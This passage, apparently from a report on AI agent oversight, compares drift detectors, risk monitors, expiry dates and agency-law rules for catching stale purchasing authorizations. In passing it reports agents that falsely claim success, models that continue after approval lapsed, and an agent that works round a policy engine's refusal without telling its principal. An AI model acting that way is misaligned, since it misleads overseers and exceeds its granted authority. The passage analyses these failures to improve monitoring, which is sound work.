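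For the purchasing agent, the loss is 1 if a purchase turns out badly and 0 otherwise. The expected loss, which statisticians call the risk, is then the rate of bad purchases. In June the agent pays June prices and its purchases stay good, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### Benign and harmful shifts

The apparent size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then fed it corrupted ones, treating a 10 percent rise in the error rate as harmful. Moving the digit within the frame arguably looks like the mildest corruption to a human, but it was the only one that consistently did harm. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the densest fog consistently did harm.

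Another detector in the same study reacted to any departure from the original distribution. In one simulation, the share of one class of cases drifted slowly from 10 to 45 percent, which hardly affected accuracy. In another, it drifted from 50 to 85 percent, which affected accuracy a good deal. The detector behaved much the same in both, even though its inputs included the true labels.

A monitor of this kind does not detect every stale authorization. When the market price falls to $6 in case A, the firm would no longer choose a $12 cap, but an agent that haggles well may still pay only $6. Losses then do not rise, so the monitor raises no alert. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the firm objects to the risk of overpaying or only to actual overpayment.

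### The test, step by step

The first step is to put an upper bound on the original risk. Suppose the firm reviewed 1,000 purchases from the period when it set the cap and found 20 bad ones. The true rate could have been somewhat above 2 percent, so the firm computes a ceiling, U, by a method that comes out too low at most 2.5 percent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, gives:

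U = 0.02 + √( ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000) ) = 0.063

This is quite loose. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes brings the ceiling down to about 3.1 percent.

The second step is to track the running risk, the average of the expected losses R₁, R₂ and so on since monitoring began:

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

After each purchase the firm uses the outcomes so far to compute a lower bound, Lₜ, on this average. The method has to guarantee that the chance of Lₜ *ever* exceeding the true running risk is at most 2.5 percent. The third step is the comparison. The firm raises an alarm when:

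Lₜ > U + tolerance

With the tighter ceiling and a tolerance of three percentage points, the lower bound has to pass 6.1 percent to raise an alarm. If the running risk is within the tolerance, an alarm means that one of the two bounds has failed, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 percent. The firm can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as 5 percent bad purchases.

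The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including a distribution that never stops drifting, but it requires independent outcomes and a loss with a known maximum. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention that financial losses may have no maximum. An authorization that caps an order at 1,000 units and the price at $12 per unit limits the loss from the purchase itself to $12,000, but a fine for buying from a sanctioned supplier could be much larger.

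### Checking after every purchase

An ordinary confidence interval keeps its stated error rate only if it is checked once, at a time fixed in advance. Checking it repeatedly causes more false alarms, as it does with DDM. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard lower bound set to a 10 percent error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once per run, but exceeded it when they recomputed the bound as the data came in.

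One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the checks, for instance by giving the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i². The first check then gets 61 percent of the allowance and the hundredth gets 0.006 percent. This is valid but wasteful, because it ignores that successive checks use almost the same data.

A confidence sequence is a better remedy. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that satisfies

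P( θ lies in Cₜ for every t ) ≥ 1 − α

where θ is the quantity of interest. An ordinary interval only promises this for a single t. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use an interval that extends this far on each side of the average:

1.7 × √( ( ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α) ) / t )

After 1,000 observations, with α at 5 percent, the interval that allows unlimited checks has a width of 0.13, compared with 0.062 for an ordinary interval. Because it is roughly twice as wide, it needs about four times as much data to match the ordinary interval's precision.

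Limiting the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is a much stricter guarantee than a long average run length (ARL). If the chance is 5 percent, at least 95 percent of monitors on unchanged data never raise an alarm, so the ARL is infinite. A firm with a hundred agents monitored this way would expect no more than five false alarms in total, however long they ran. The stricter guarantee makes detection slower. Lorden showed how to give it up in exchange for faster detection. His procedure starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, the combined procedure has an ARL of at least 1/δ.

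### How a good record delays the alarm

The running risk has a serious drawback for an agent with a long history. Suppose 2 percent of its first 1,000 actions caused harm, the rate then jumps to 12 percent, and the firm tolerates a running average of 5 percent. Suppose also that the firm knows all these rates exactly, so that it doesn't need to wait for statistical evidence. After n further actions the running average is:

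(20 + 0.12n) / (1,000 + n)

This passes 5 percent only when n reaches about 429, after about 51 harmful outcomes. In general, the wait is the number of earlier actions times (tolerated rate − old rate) / (new rate − tolerated rate), so it grows in proportion to the length of the good record.

| Actions before the change | Further actions until the average passes 5% | Harmful outcomes among them |
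| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 43 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 429 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 4,286 | 514 |

A smaller deterioration takes even longer to detect. If the rate rises to 6 percent after 1,000 actions, the running average takes another 3,000 actions to pass 5 percent. A real test is also slower than the table shows. With the worked example's threshold of 6.1 percent, the 429 actions become about 695, without allowing for sampling error in the running average.

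Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the running average because they want to detect persistent degradation, not momentary violations. That is reasonable for someone who cares about total harm over a system's lifetime, but it suits authorizations less well. Staleness is defined by what the principal would grant under present conditions, so a good record last spring doesn't justify accepting a 12 percent rate now.

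Monitoring the present risk instead of the average does not automatically solve the problem. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) monitors the present risk by betting against the claim that it is at most 5 percent. The bettor starts with $1, and each action multiplies the money by 1 + λ(z − 0.05), where z is the loss and λ sets the size of the bet. The alarm goes off at $20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 percent. If the true rate of harm is 12 percent, the best λ is about 1.47, so each harmful outcome multiplies the money by 2.4 and each harmless one by 0.93.

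If the bettor starts on the day the rate jumps to 12 percent, they reach $20 after about 80 actions, ten of them harmful. If the same bettor has already bet through 1,000 good actions, they have lost almost all their money and need about 1,600 actions to win it back. This is why Timans and colleagues' formula gives a longer worst-case delay when the change comes later.

In practice they vary the bet, and they protect the money by not betting whenever the average loss so far is below the tolerated level. But if that average covers the whole past, betting resumes only once the average exceeds 5 percent, which takes the same 429 actions as before. They suggest averaging over a sliding window of recent outcomes instead, such as the last 50. The monitor then reacts faster, but is more likely to resume betting because of a short run of bad luck.

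### Looking backward from the latest action

Shekhar and Ramdas avoid the dilution without having to choose a window length. At every step they build two confidence sequences. The forward one starts with the first action and adds later ones. The backward one starts with the latest action and adds earlier ones, so its first intervals depend only on recent outcomes. To detect a rise in harm, they compare the lowest upper bound from the forward sequence with the highest lower bound from the backward one. The detector raises an alarm when the backward bound is above the forward bound, because no single rate would then fit both the old outcomes and the recent ones.

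In the example, after 200 actions at the new rate, the running average is still only 3.7 percent (44 harmful outcomes in 1,200 actions). The backward sequence at one point covers exactly those 200 actions, 12 percent of which were harmful. It then extends to the 1,000 earlier actions, but they cannot weaken the bound it has already reached.

Lorden's restarted tests have the same advantage. In the betting version, one bettor starts with $1 when the change occurs. With the alarm set at $10,000, which guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000, that bettor needs about 244 actions, 29 of them harmful, to trigger it, whether the good record was 1,000 or 10,000 actions long. For yes-or-no outcomes and a fixed bet, this procedure is CUSUM applied to the labels, with 5 percent as the old rate and 12 percent as the new one.

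Shekhar and Ramdas prove that their detector has an average run length (ARL) of at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Once enough data precede the change to estimate the old rate, their bound on the expected delay does not depend on when the change happens. For a detector that uses only the forward sequence, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. If the change comes after a single observation, no method can detect it by comparing old data with new. An authorization that was wrong from the first day would therefore pass this test unless the firm specifies an acceptable rate of harm.

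The method assumes very little about the data, so it is slower than CUSUM on data that suit CUSUM. In one trial with normally distributed data, the mean rose by 0.4 standard deviations at observation 800, and the method raised an alarm 464 observations later. A CUSUM designed for exactly that shift, with an ARL of 10,000, would take about 71 observations.

A later simplification drops the backward sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) had warned that an experimenter who keeps only the values common to all intervals so far may end up with none. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023), Shekhar and Ramdas use this empty intersection as the alarm. They start a new confidence sequence at every step and declare a change when no value lies in all of them. The ARL is at least 1/α, and the method allows observations to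 depend on one another, as successive purchases from the same supplier probably would.

### Adapting to mild shifts

Another way to ignore benign shifts is to adjust the monitor for them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alarm is unnecessary if the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well, but is needed if it starts to see much older patients than before or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

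WATCH compares the model's error on each new case with its errors on a set of reference cases. The p-value is the share of reference errors that are larger, with ties broken at random. While nothing has changed, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. WATCH keeps a running score that tends to grow when they don't, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, WATCH starts giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If the shift is mild, the reweighted p-values stay evenly spread and no alarm follows. If the new inputs are too unlike anything in the reference set, or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the p-values bunch together and the alarm goes off. An alarm with no shift in the inputs suggests that the relation has changed, for example because of a new microbe.

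On photographs with artificially changed brightness, the version without reweighting raised an alarm at the mildest level. WATCH raised no alarm at the mild and middle levels but did at the most severe. Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly the tests detected a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The table gives the average delay, in observations, on three datasets. The running-risk test is Podkopaev and Ramdas's, applied to how often a prediction interval misses the true value.

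| Dataset | Running-risk test | Restarted running-risk test | WATCH | Restarted WATCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 537 | 111 | 116 | 102 |
| Bicycle hire | 603 | 154 | 190 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 803 | 193 | 173 | 143 |

The unrestarted tests had at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarted ones had an average run length (ARL) of 20,000. Prinster and colleagues emphasise that WATCH detects shifts over three times as fast as the running-risk test. The second column matters more for choosing a monitor. Restarting the running-risk test, under the weaker guarantee about false alarms, makes its detection about four to five times as fast and removes most of WATCH's lead. However, the restarted test needs a lot of computation, because its computing time grows with the square of the number of observations.

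The general theory requires that each new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper left out this assumption. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The assumption holds automatically in the setting of their experiments, so the correction does not affect the experimental results.

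WATCH could miss a shift that makes an authorization harmful, because it treats a shift as mild when the model can still predict accurately. Suppose the firm attached WATCH to a model that predicts which purchases will turn out badly. If the market price falls to $6 and the agent starts paying $11, the model may correctly predict that these purchases are bad. Its errors would then stay small, and WATCH could raise no alarm while the firm lost money. A test on the rate of bad purchases would eventually raise an alarm.

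### When few outcomes are known

All these tests need labels, so somebody has to check whether purchases were good. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, in batches, or for only some actions, but the lower bound rises slowly when there are few labels.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, do without labels once the system is running. They first train a second model to predict the size of the main model's error from the inputs alone. Using old labeled cases, they then choose a cutoff on the predicted error, so that the cases above it mostly do have large errors. In operation they count how many cases the second model flags and subtract the share it flagged wrongly on the old data:

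share with large errors ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged before

If the second model flags 10 percent of current purchases, and it wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of old purchases, then at least 8.5 percent of current purchases are bad, before allowing for sampling error. The rest of the procedure follows Podkopaev and Ramdas. The procedure limits false alarms as long as wrong flags do not become more common, on average, than they were in the old data. Nobody can check that assumption without current labels, though Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests.

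The second model does not have to be accurate, because it only has to separate bad cases from good ones. On four datasets covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts by withholding some groups from training and adding them back later. The second model explained only about 10 to 26 percent of the variation in errors. The method still caught 83 percent of the harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors directly into the original test caught 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false.

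Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied it to the other states and to later years. The method caught 48 percent of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after the shift began, and only 2 percent of its alarms were false. The plug-in version caught 1 percent of the harmful shifts. A firm could trust an alarm from such a monitor, but the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

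Case B shows that the absence of an alarm can be misleading. The assumption about wrong flags holds perfectly, and the second model predicts the same error for the sanctioned supplier's orders as before, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

Zhang and colleagues keep a few true labels and let another model grade the rest. Their estimate of the current risk adds two parts:

estimate = average loss on unreviewed cases according to the grader + ( average true loss on reviewed cases − average loss on those same cases according to the grader )

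Suppose the grader labels 8 percent of unreviewed purchases as bad. Among the reviewed purchases, people label 12 percent as bad and the grader labels 7 percent. The estimate is 8 + (12 − 7) = 13 percent. Adding the 5-point difference cancels the grader's bias on average, however inaccurate the grader is, as long as the reviewed purchases are a random sample of current ones. If a firm reviewed only purchases that drew complaints, the difference would no longer be guaranteed to cancel the bias.

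A good grader makes the estimate less noisy, so the lower bound can pass the threshold sooner. The method weights the grader's contribution using past data, giving it less weight when the grader's judgements track the true ones poorly. But combining the grader's judgements with the true ones widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound. The grader speeds up detection only if the reduction in noise outweighs this effect.

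The gains so far are modest. Zhang and colleagues used one labeled and fifteen unlabeled cases per step, and accepted a 25 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. In an image task, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for the test that used labels alone. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm in the period they studied.

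Their language-model experiment is closer to an agent's work. A small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and everyday reasoning while a second language model graded its answers. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues fed in harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The running average of the risk passed the limit 80 steps later, at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the grader and about step 530 without it, which is about 300 and 330 steps after the questions changed.

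The quality of the grader mattered more. With the weight set from past data, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest grader they tried and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Today's models would probably do better on such questions, but judging whether an agent has done its job is a different task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the state of their environment shows that they failed. In some customer-service settings, 45 to 48 percent of failures were of this kind. At the same budget for human review, simple word-frequency classifiers found four to eight times as many of them as the best language-model judge. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a grader that accepts the agent's false report of success delays the alarm but does not invalidate the bound, because the reviewed cases correct for the error. A monitor that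 relied on the grader alone would record those failures as successes.

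## Expiry dates and condition checks instead of detection

Drift detectors and risk monitors leave the agent's authority in force until enough evidence builds up against it. Many security engineers would reverse that default by checking conditions before every action and requiring the authority to be renewed on a schedule, so that nobody would have to work out when the world changed.

### Checking authority when the agent acts

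*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, compares stale authority to a software flaw called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks a fact and then acts on the result after the fact has changed. With an AI agent, the check happens when the principal issues the grant, and the use may come weeks later.

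They propose that the system check, at the time of each action, whether the agent's authority still holds given the current state of the principal, the agent and the conditions behind the grant. If the system cannot establish that it does, it should refuse the action. They accept exceptions where refusing would do more harm than continuing, as with emergency access, but want designers to justify each one explicitly. A manufacturer whose production line would stop for lack of a $10 part might well write such an exception for small orders.

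Bucci and colleagues think authority should end when its justification ends, and that an expiry date only limits how long a stale grant can stay in use. They also distinguish how long a credential lasts from how long the task it serves lasts. Many systems give an agent short-lived access tokens and replace them automatically, so a token issued this morning can belong to a task that ended last month. In case C, the purchasing agent could receive a new token every hour and keep buying parts for an abandoned product. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". An automatic refresh is not a renewal in the sense used here, because the principal never confirms anything.

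Windley's *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* would put the check in a policy engine separate from the agent. Windley distinguishes standing authority, which depends on who the agent is, from delegated authority, which depends on why it is acting. A principal delegates for a specific purpose, under defined conditions and for a limited time. The agent draws up a plan, but the policy engine must compare each step with the delegation before the agent can carry it out. Windley keeps language models out of the engine because enforcement has to be consistent and auditable.

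When the engine refuses a step, the agent replans with the refusal in mind. Windley regards the refusal as useful feedback, which may lead the agent to try another approach or escalate to a person. If the engine blocks an order because the market price has left its expected range, the principal needs to know. An agent that instead finds a permitted way to finish the job may never tell the principal that the authorization is out of date.

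### The purchasing authorization with explicit conditions

The table shows how a version of the manufacturer's grant with explicit conditions would handle the three cases.

| Condition | Case A: market price falls to $6 | Case B: supplier becomes unlawful | Case C: firm leaves the product line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cap is valid while the market price is between $9 and $11 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
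| The supplier is not on today's sanctions list | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The current production plan calls for the component | Missed | Missed | Caught once somebody updates the plan |
| Authority ends after 30 days or $120,000 of purchases, unless renewed | Limited | Limited | Limited |

The sanctions check is the best of these. A government publishes the list, the answer is yes or no, and one lookup before the order catches a change that neither a price detector nor a label-free risk monitor would detect. If the firm orders on Monday and pays a month later, the government could add the supplier to the list in between, so the firm would need to check again before paying. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that a race between a request and a revocation is unavoidable, so even frequent checks leave a short window in which a change can be missed.

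The price condition is hard to set well because quotes are noisy. With the earlier example's standard deviation of $1, about 32 percent of single quotes would fall outside the $9 to $11 range on ordinary days, and each would stop the agent from buying. The firm could instead use the average of the last 20 quotes, which would almost never leave the range by chance. But after a fall to $6, that average would take five or six quotes to drop below $9, whereas a CUSUM designed for such a fall needs one or two. A condition on a noisy quantity is a drift detector with a simple rule, so the firm faces the same tradeoff between false alarms and delay. False alarms also do more harm here, since each one blocks a purchase instead of just sending a message.

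Another problem is that the upper limit of $11 stops the agent from buying if the price rises to $11.50, even though the $2 of slack in the cap was meant to allow such purchases. The original cap already protects the firm against high prices, so only the lower limit adds anything in case A.

In Case C, the condition check depends on the firm's own records. If management decides to leave the product line and the planners remove the component from the production plan that afternoon, the next order fails the check. If management keeps the decision quiet for two months, the plan still calls for the part and the agent keeps buying. Naming a purpose in the grant does not solve this, because nobody has told the agent that the product is being discontinued, and it can truthfully report that it is buying parts for that product.

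Some changes would get past every line of the table except the last. Suppose a government puts a 30 percent import duty on the component. The market price is still $10, the supplier is lawful and the production plan has not changed, but the firm now pays another $3 a unit and would prefer a domestic supplier. No condition refers to duties, because nobody thought of them when writing the conditions. Adding conditions helps only with changes that somebody foresees, and it can block more good orders. If each of ten conditions wrongly fails on 1 percent of good orders, independently of the others, the system blocks nearly 10 percent of them.

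The expiry line only limits the damage from changes that nobody foresaw. With a budget of $120,000, the agent can buy 10,000 units at the full $12. In case A, the firm could overpay by at most $60,000 before the authority lapsed. In case C, it could spend the whole $120,000 on parts it does not want. A budget gives better protection than a date against a fast agent, which can do months of purchasing in an afternoon.

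### Time limits in practice

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, includes a rule of this kind (OpenAI, 2025). An agent and its user must agree on a scope that sets which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The agent must keep to this scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. A suggested format records the permitted tools, cutoff time and maximum cost. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything.

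OpenAI added the rule on scopes on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI did move a neighbouring rule, on limiting side effects, from the level that users cannot override to one that they can. The timer rule may also have changed in wording or force.

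The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully match it. A timer that the model is only supposed to respect is weaker than one that a separate program enforces. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models mostly carried on after an approval had lost its basis, which is a reason to prefer enforcement outside the model. The record format would allow this, because an ordinary program can read a time and a cost limit and block whatever exceeds them.

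Renewal also needs a principal who is able to answer. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems track whether the person behind a grant can still direct or revoke it, and they define five states:

- normal
- temporarily unavailable
- impaired
- unresponsive
- permanently incapacitated

During a short absence, the person's earlier instructions would stay in force. If the person became unresponsive, authority would pass to someone they had named in advance. If they became impaired, the system would hold any new instructions until the person recovered.

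To tell these states apart, the system would compare the person's responsiveness and habits with a baseline. This is drift detection again, applied to the principal instead of the market, and it would also produce false alarms, for example when somebody takes an unusually long holiday. It would not help in case C either, where the firm's managers are present and capable.

### Renewal and detection at the same cost in interruptions

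A fair comparison must allow both methods the same number of interruptions. Suppose the principal will accept one interruption per 1,000 actions while nothing is wrong. The firm can then either require a renewal every 1,000 actions or use a detector that reads one new observation per action and has an ARL of 1,000.

If the principal notices a mismatch at the first opportunity, the authorization never stays stale for more than 1,000 actions. The average is 500 if the change is equally likely to come at any point between renewals. The size of the change doesn't affect either figure.

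The detector's delay depends on the size of the change. The first-order formula, ln(ARL)/KL, gives about 345 actions for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations and about 1,380 for a shift of 0.1. By this formula, the two methods would break even at a shift of about 0.17. But 1,380 is too high, because a CUSUM with an ARL of 1,000 raises an alarm after 1,000 observations on average even if nothing changes, and a shift in the direction it monitors can only bring the alarm forward. The finer formula for normal data corrects most of this error and makes the comparison much more favourable to the detector.

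| Change in the monitored data | Renewal every 1,000 actions | Detector, first-order formula | Detector, finer formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 500 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 345 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 1,380 | 243 |
| 0.04 | 500 | 8,630 | 497 |
| No change in the data | 500 | no limit | 1,000 |

The break-even point is therefore about 0.04 standard deviations, or four cents on the component's price, which is too little for any firm to rewrite its authorization. These figures assume independent observations and a CUSUM designed for the exact shift that occurs. The second assumption matters little, since a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.2 breaks even at about 0.045. Dependence matters more, since a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive quotes raises the break-even point to about 0.07, but that is still only seven cents. When a change shows up in the monitored data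 and is large enough to matter, a detector should easily do better.

The last row supports using renewal. In case C, the detector will eventually raise an alarm by chance, and the principal may then review the grant and realise that it is out of date. The detector therefore works like a renewal scheme with random dates. The alarm comes about 1,000 actions after the change on average, twice as long as with fixed renewals, because random dates leave some very long gaps and a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

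A firm can also split its allowance between a renewal every 2,000 actions and a detector whose ARL is 2,000. Together they still interrupt the principal about once per 1,000 actions. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises only from 10 actions to 12. For a change that leaves no trace in the data, the average stale time is about 740 actions, compared with 1,000 for the detector alone and 500 for renewal alone. A firm worried about both kinds of change would probably do better with a mixture like this than with either method alone.

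### How carefully people read what they renew

All of this assumes that the principal reads the renewal request properly. Suppose instead that the principal notices the mismatch at each renewal with probability q. The first renewal after the change comes T/2 actions later on average, where T is the interval between renewals. It takes 1/q renewals on average before the principal notices, which adds 1/q − 1 further intervals:

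mean stale time = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

If T is 1,000 and q is 0.5, the authorization stays stale for 1,500 actions on average, three times as long as with a fully attentive principal. If q is 0.1, it stays stale for 9,500 actions on average.

The formula treats each renewal as an independent chance to notice the mismatch, which is probably too optimistic, because somebody who overlooked it last month is likely to overlook it again. Suppose half of a firm's managers notice a mismatch 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. The average q is still 0.5, but the mean stale time is about 5,100 actions, nearly all of it due to the less attentive half.

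Asking more often can backfire if people pay less attention to frequent requests. For a principal whose q is 0.5, halving the interval to 500 actions helps only if q stays above about 0.29. Below that, the firm has doubled the interruptions and the authorization stays stale for longer.

Bucci and colleagues expect attention to fall in this way. They argue that if a system demands the same confirmation for every action, people will rationally grant it broad authority to stop the interruptions. They recommend matching the checks to the consequences of each action. OpenAI also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything. Both warnings are plausible, but neither source supports its warning with measurements of how people review repeated requests from AI agents. The size of the effect matters because renewal every 1,000 actions gives a tolerable result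 if q is 0.5 and a very poor one if q is 0.1.

A firm could measure q for its own staff by inserting some renewal requests with a deliberate error, such as a cap at twice the market price, and counting how many the reviewers reject. It would have to make sure that approving a test request had no effect. The firm could not infer q from the share of ordinary requests its reviewers approve, because if one grant in 50 is stale, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of renewals and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100 percent.

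Inattention also delays the response to a detector's alarms. If the principal acts on only half of them and the detector restarts after each one, the average delay for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations doubles from 111 actions to about 220. But an alarm points to something specific. "The market price was $10 when you set this cap and is now $6" is harder to answer without thinking than a form that asks whether the authorization is still correct. A renewal request could include the same comparison, which would probably raise q in case A.

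The value of q will also differ between the purchasing cases. In case B, the manager may not know about the sanctions and could renew the supplier list after reading every name on it. In case C, the firm already knows the answer, so a direct question such as "do you still want this component?" might be enough, but only if it reaches somebody who knows about the decision. A purchasing clerk whom management has not told will read the request carefully and still renew the authorization.

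## Acting on the principal's present wishes

Expiry dates and condition checks can stop an agent from acting, but until they do, the agent still judges its actions by the text of the grant. On the fourth view, the agent itself should judge before each action whether the principal would still want it, and stop or ask if in doubt, as the law has long expected of human agents.

### What the law expects of a human agent

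The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains rules from an influential summary of American common law. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes it to act. Under section 3.09, that authority can end by agreement. It can also end without the principal revoking it, when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent".

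In the silver case, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, an agent with orders to buy may reasonably infer from the overnight doubling of the price that the agency should end or pause. An outbreak of war has the same effect if the principal, knowing of the war, would presumably not want the agent to continue. This test is very close to the definition of a stale authorization. A change in the law that makes the task illegal also ends the agency, which covers case B.

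But the legal test depends on what the agent should conclude the principal wants, while staleness depends on what the principal would actually want. In case A, an agent that sees quotes of $6 should conclude that the firm no longer wants to pay $12. It can still assume that the firm wants the component at $6, so only part of its authority has lapsed. In case C, the agent sees no sign that the firm is leaving the product line, so its authority continues in law even though the authorization is stale. Even an explicit revocation or the death of an individual principal ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. These rules determine who is responsible for an unwanted order, but they don't help the agent recognize one.

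### Reading old instructions in light of present wishes

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the work of Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the Restatement. She argues that an agent should interpret an instruction according to what the principal wants when the agent acts, not what the principal wanted when giving it. The principal keeps the right to direct the agent throughout the relationship, so an instruction is one message in a continuing exchange. A party to a contract may have relied on its original terms, but an agent has no comparable interest in an instruction's original meaning. The agent's duty of loyalty also forbids it to exploit a gap in the instructions for its own benefit.

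Suppose a stable owner tells an agent "buy no more horses" because all twenty stalls are full. A month later, the owner sells eight horses and tells the agent to enter a race for which the stable has no suitable horse. The agent would refuse to buy one if it applied the old instruction as it was originally meant, but if it considered the owner's present wishes, it would notice that the stalls are no longer full, so the reason for the ban is gone, and that the new instruction probably calls for a purchase.

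Suppose a patrol has orders to watch a road and report back. It comes across an enemy general with a small escort and captures him, reasoning that any commander would want this. But the commander knows of secret peace talks, which the capture may wreck. The patrol reasoned sensibly from what it knew, and the commander could not have told it about the talks. A limit can protect something the agent does not know about, so an agent that sees no reason for a limit should be slow to conclude that there is none.

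The owner's agent had evidence from what the owner said and did, whereas the patrol relied on a general idea of what commanders want. The Restatement seems to allow for this difference. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, the agent follows its own reasonable understanding of its instructions "when the agent determines how to act". Its view of the principal's *objectives*, however, must fit what the principal has communicated and what a reasonable person would infer from "the circumstances creating the agency". An agent can thus update its reading of its instructions more freely than its view of what the principal is trying to achieve.

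### Narrowing authority and widening it

One way to avoid the patrol's mistake is to let an agent infer that it has less authority than the grant gives it, but never more. Let A be the set of actions that the principal granted, as before, and let N be the set that the agent thinks the principal would permit now. The agent may then take only actions that lie in both:

permitted actions = A ∩ N

In case A, the agent might infer that the firm would now pay at most $7, and it would stop there despite the $12 cap. The patrol would leave the general alone. The agent at the stable would have to ask before buying a horse, which would take a minute of the owner's time.

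The law is broadly similar. Under section 3.09, circumstances alone can end an agent's authority. To have authority at all, the agent needs a belief that accords with the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct. An agent also has implied authority to do unmentioned things that the task requires, such as buying fuel to deliver a package across the country, but this authority is kept fairly close to the task. In one case that Open Casebook describes, the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form had no authority to do so.

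One practical reason for the asymmetry is that a firm can usually place a missed order later, but may not be able to cancel a contract its agent should not have signed. Under section 3.11, a supplier who reasonably believes the agent still has authority may be able to hold the firm to the contract even after the agent's actual authority has ended. The asymmetry also makes the agent harder to manipulate. A supplier who convinces it that the manager would now accept $15 gains nothing, because $15 is outside the original grant. A competitor could still trick the agent into buying too little, but that is often easier to fix.

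The rule works badly when inaction causes harm. Suppose the market price rises to $13 and the factory has two days of parts left. Paying a dollar over the cap on 1,000 units adds $1,000, while a stopped production line costs, say, $20,000 a day. The firm would want the parts, but the rule doesn't allow the agent to buy them.

Even an inference that narrows authority can be dangerous. If the principal in the silver case has promised to deliver silver next week, a sharp price rise may be a reason to buy immediately. An agent that stops buying leaves the principal exposed to further increases. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent sent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. It has to weigh the higher price against leaving the household without a staple food, and neither choice is clearly the cautious one.

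A grant can contain duties as well as permissions. An agent permitted to buy at up to $12 may wait for a better price. But an agent instructed to pay an insurance premium every month must pay it, and the policy may lapse if the agent stops because it suspects that the principal has lost interest. A better rule would let the agent leave a permission unused based on what it infers about the principal's wishes, but require it to contact the principal before dropping a duty. The agent would still have to refuse if the act had become illegal, since the duty to obey covers only lawful instructions.

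The law also gives agents some leeway in emergencies. Kolt describes a rule that lets an agent appoint a subagent in unforeseen circumstances when it cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. A firm could write a similar exception into its grant. It might, for instance, let the agent pay up to $15 a unit for a single order of 1,000 units if the line would otherwise stop within two days and no manager answers within four hours. The exception would cost the firm at most $3,000 more than the old cap allows. The agent still could not widen its own authority by inference, because the firm itself would have granted the exception.

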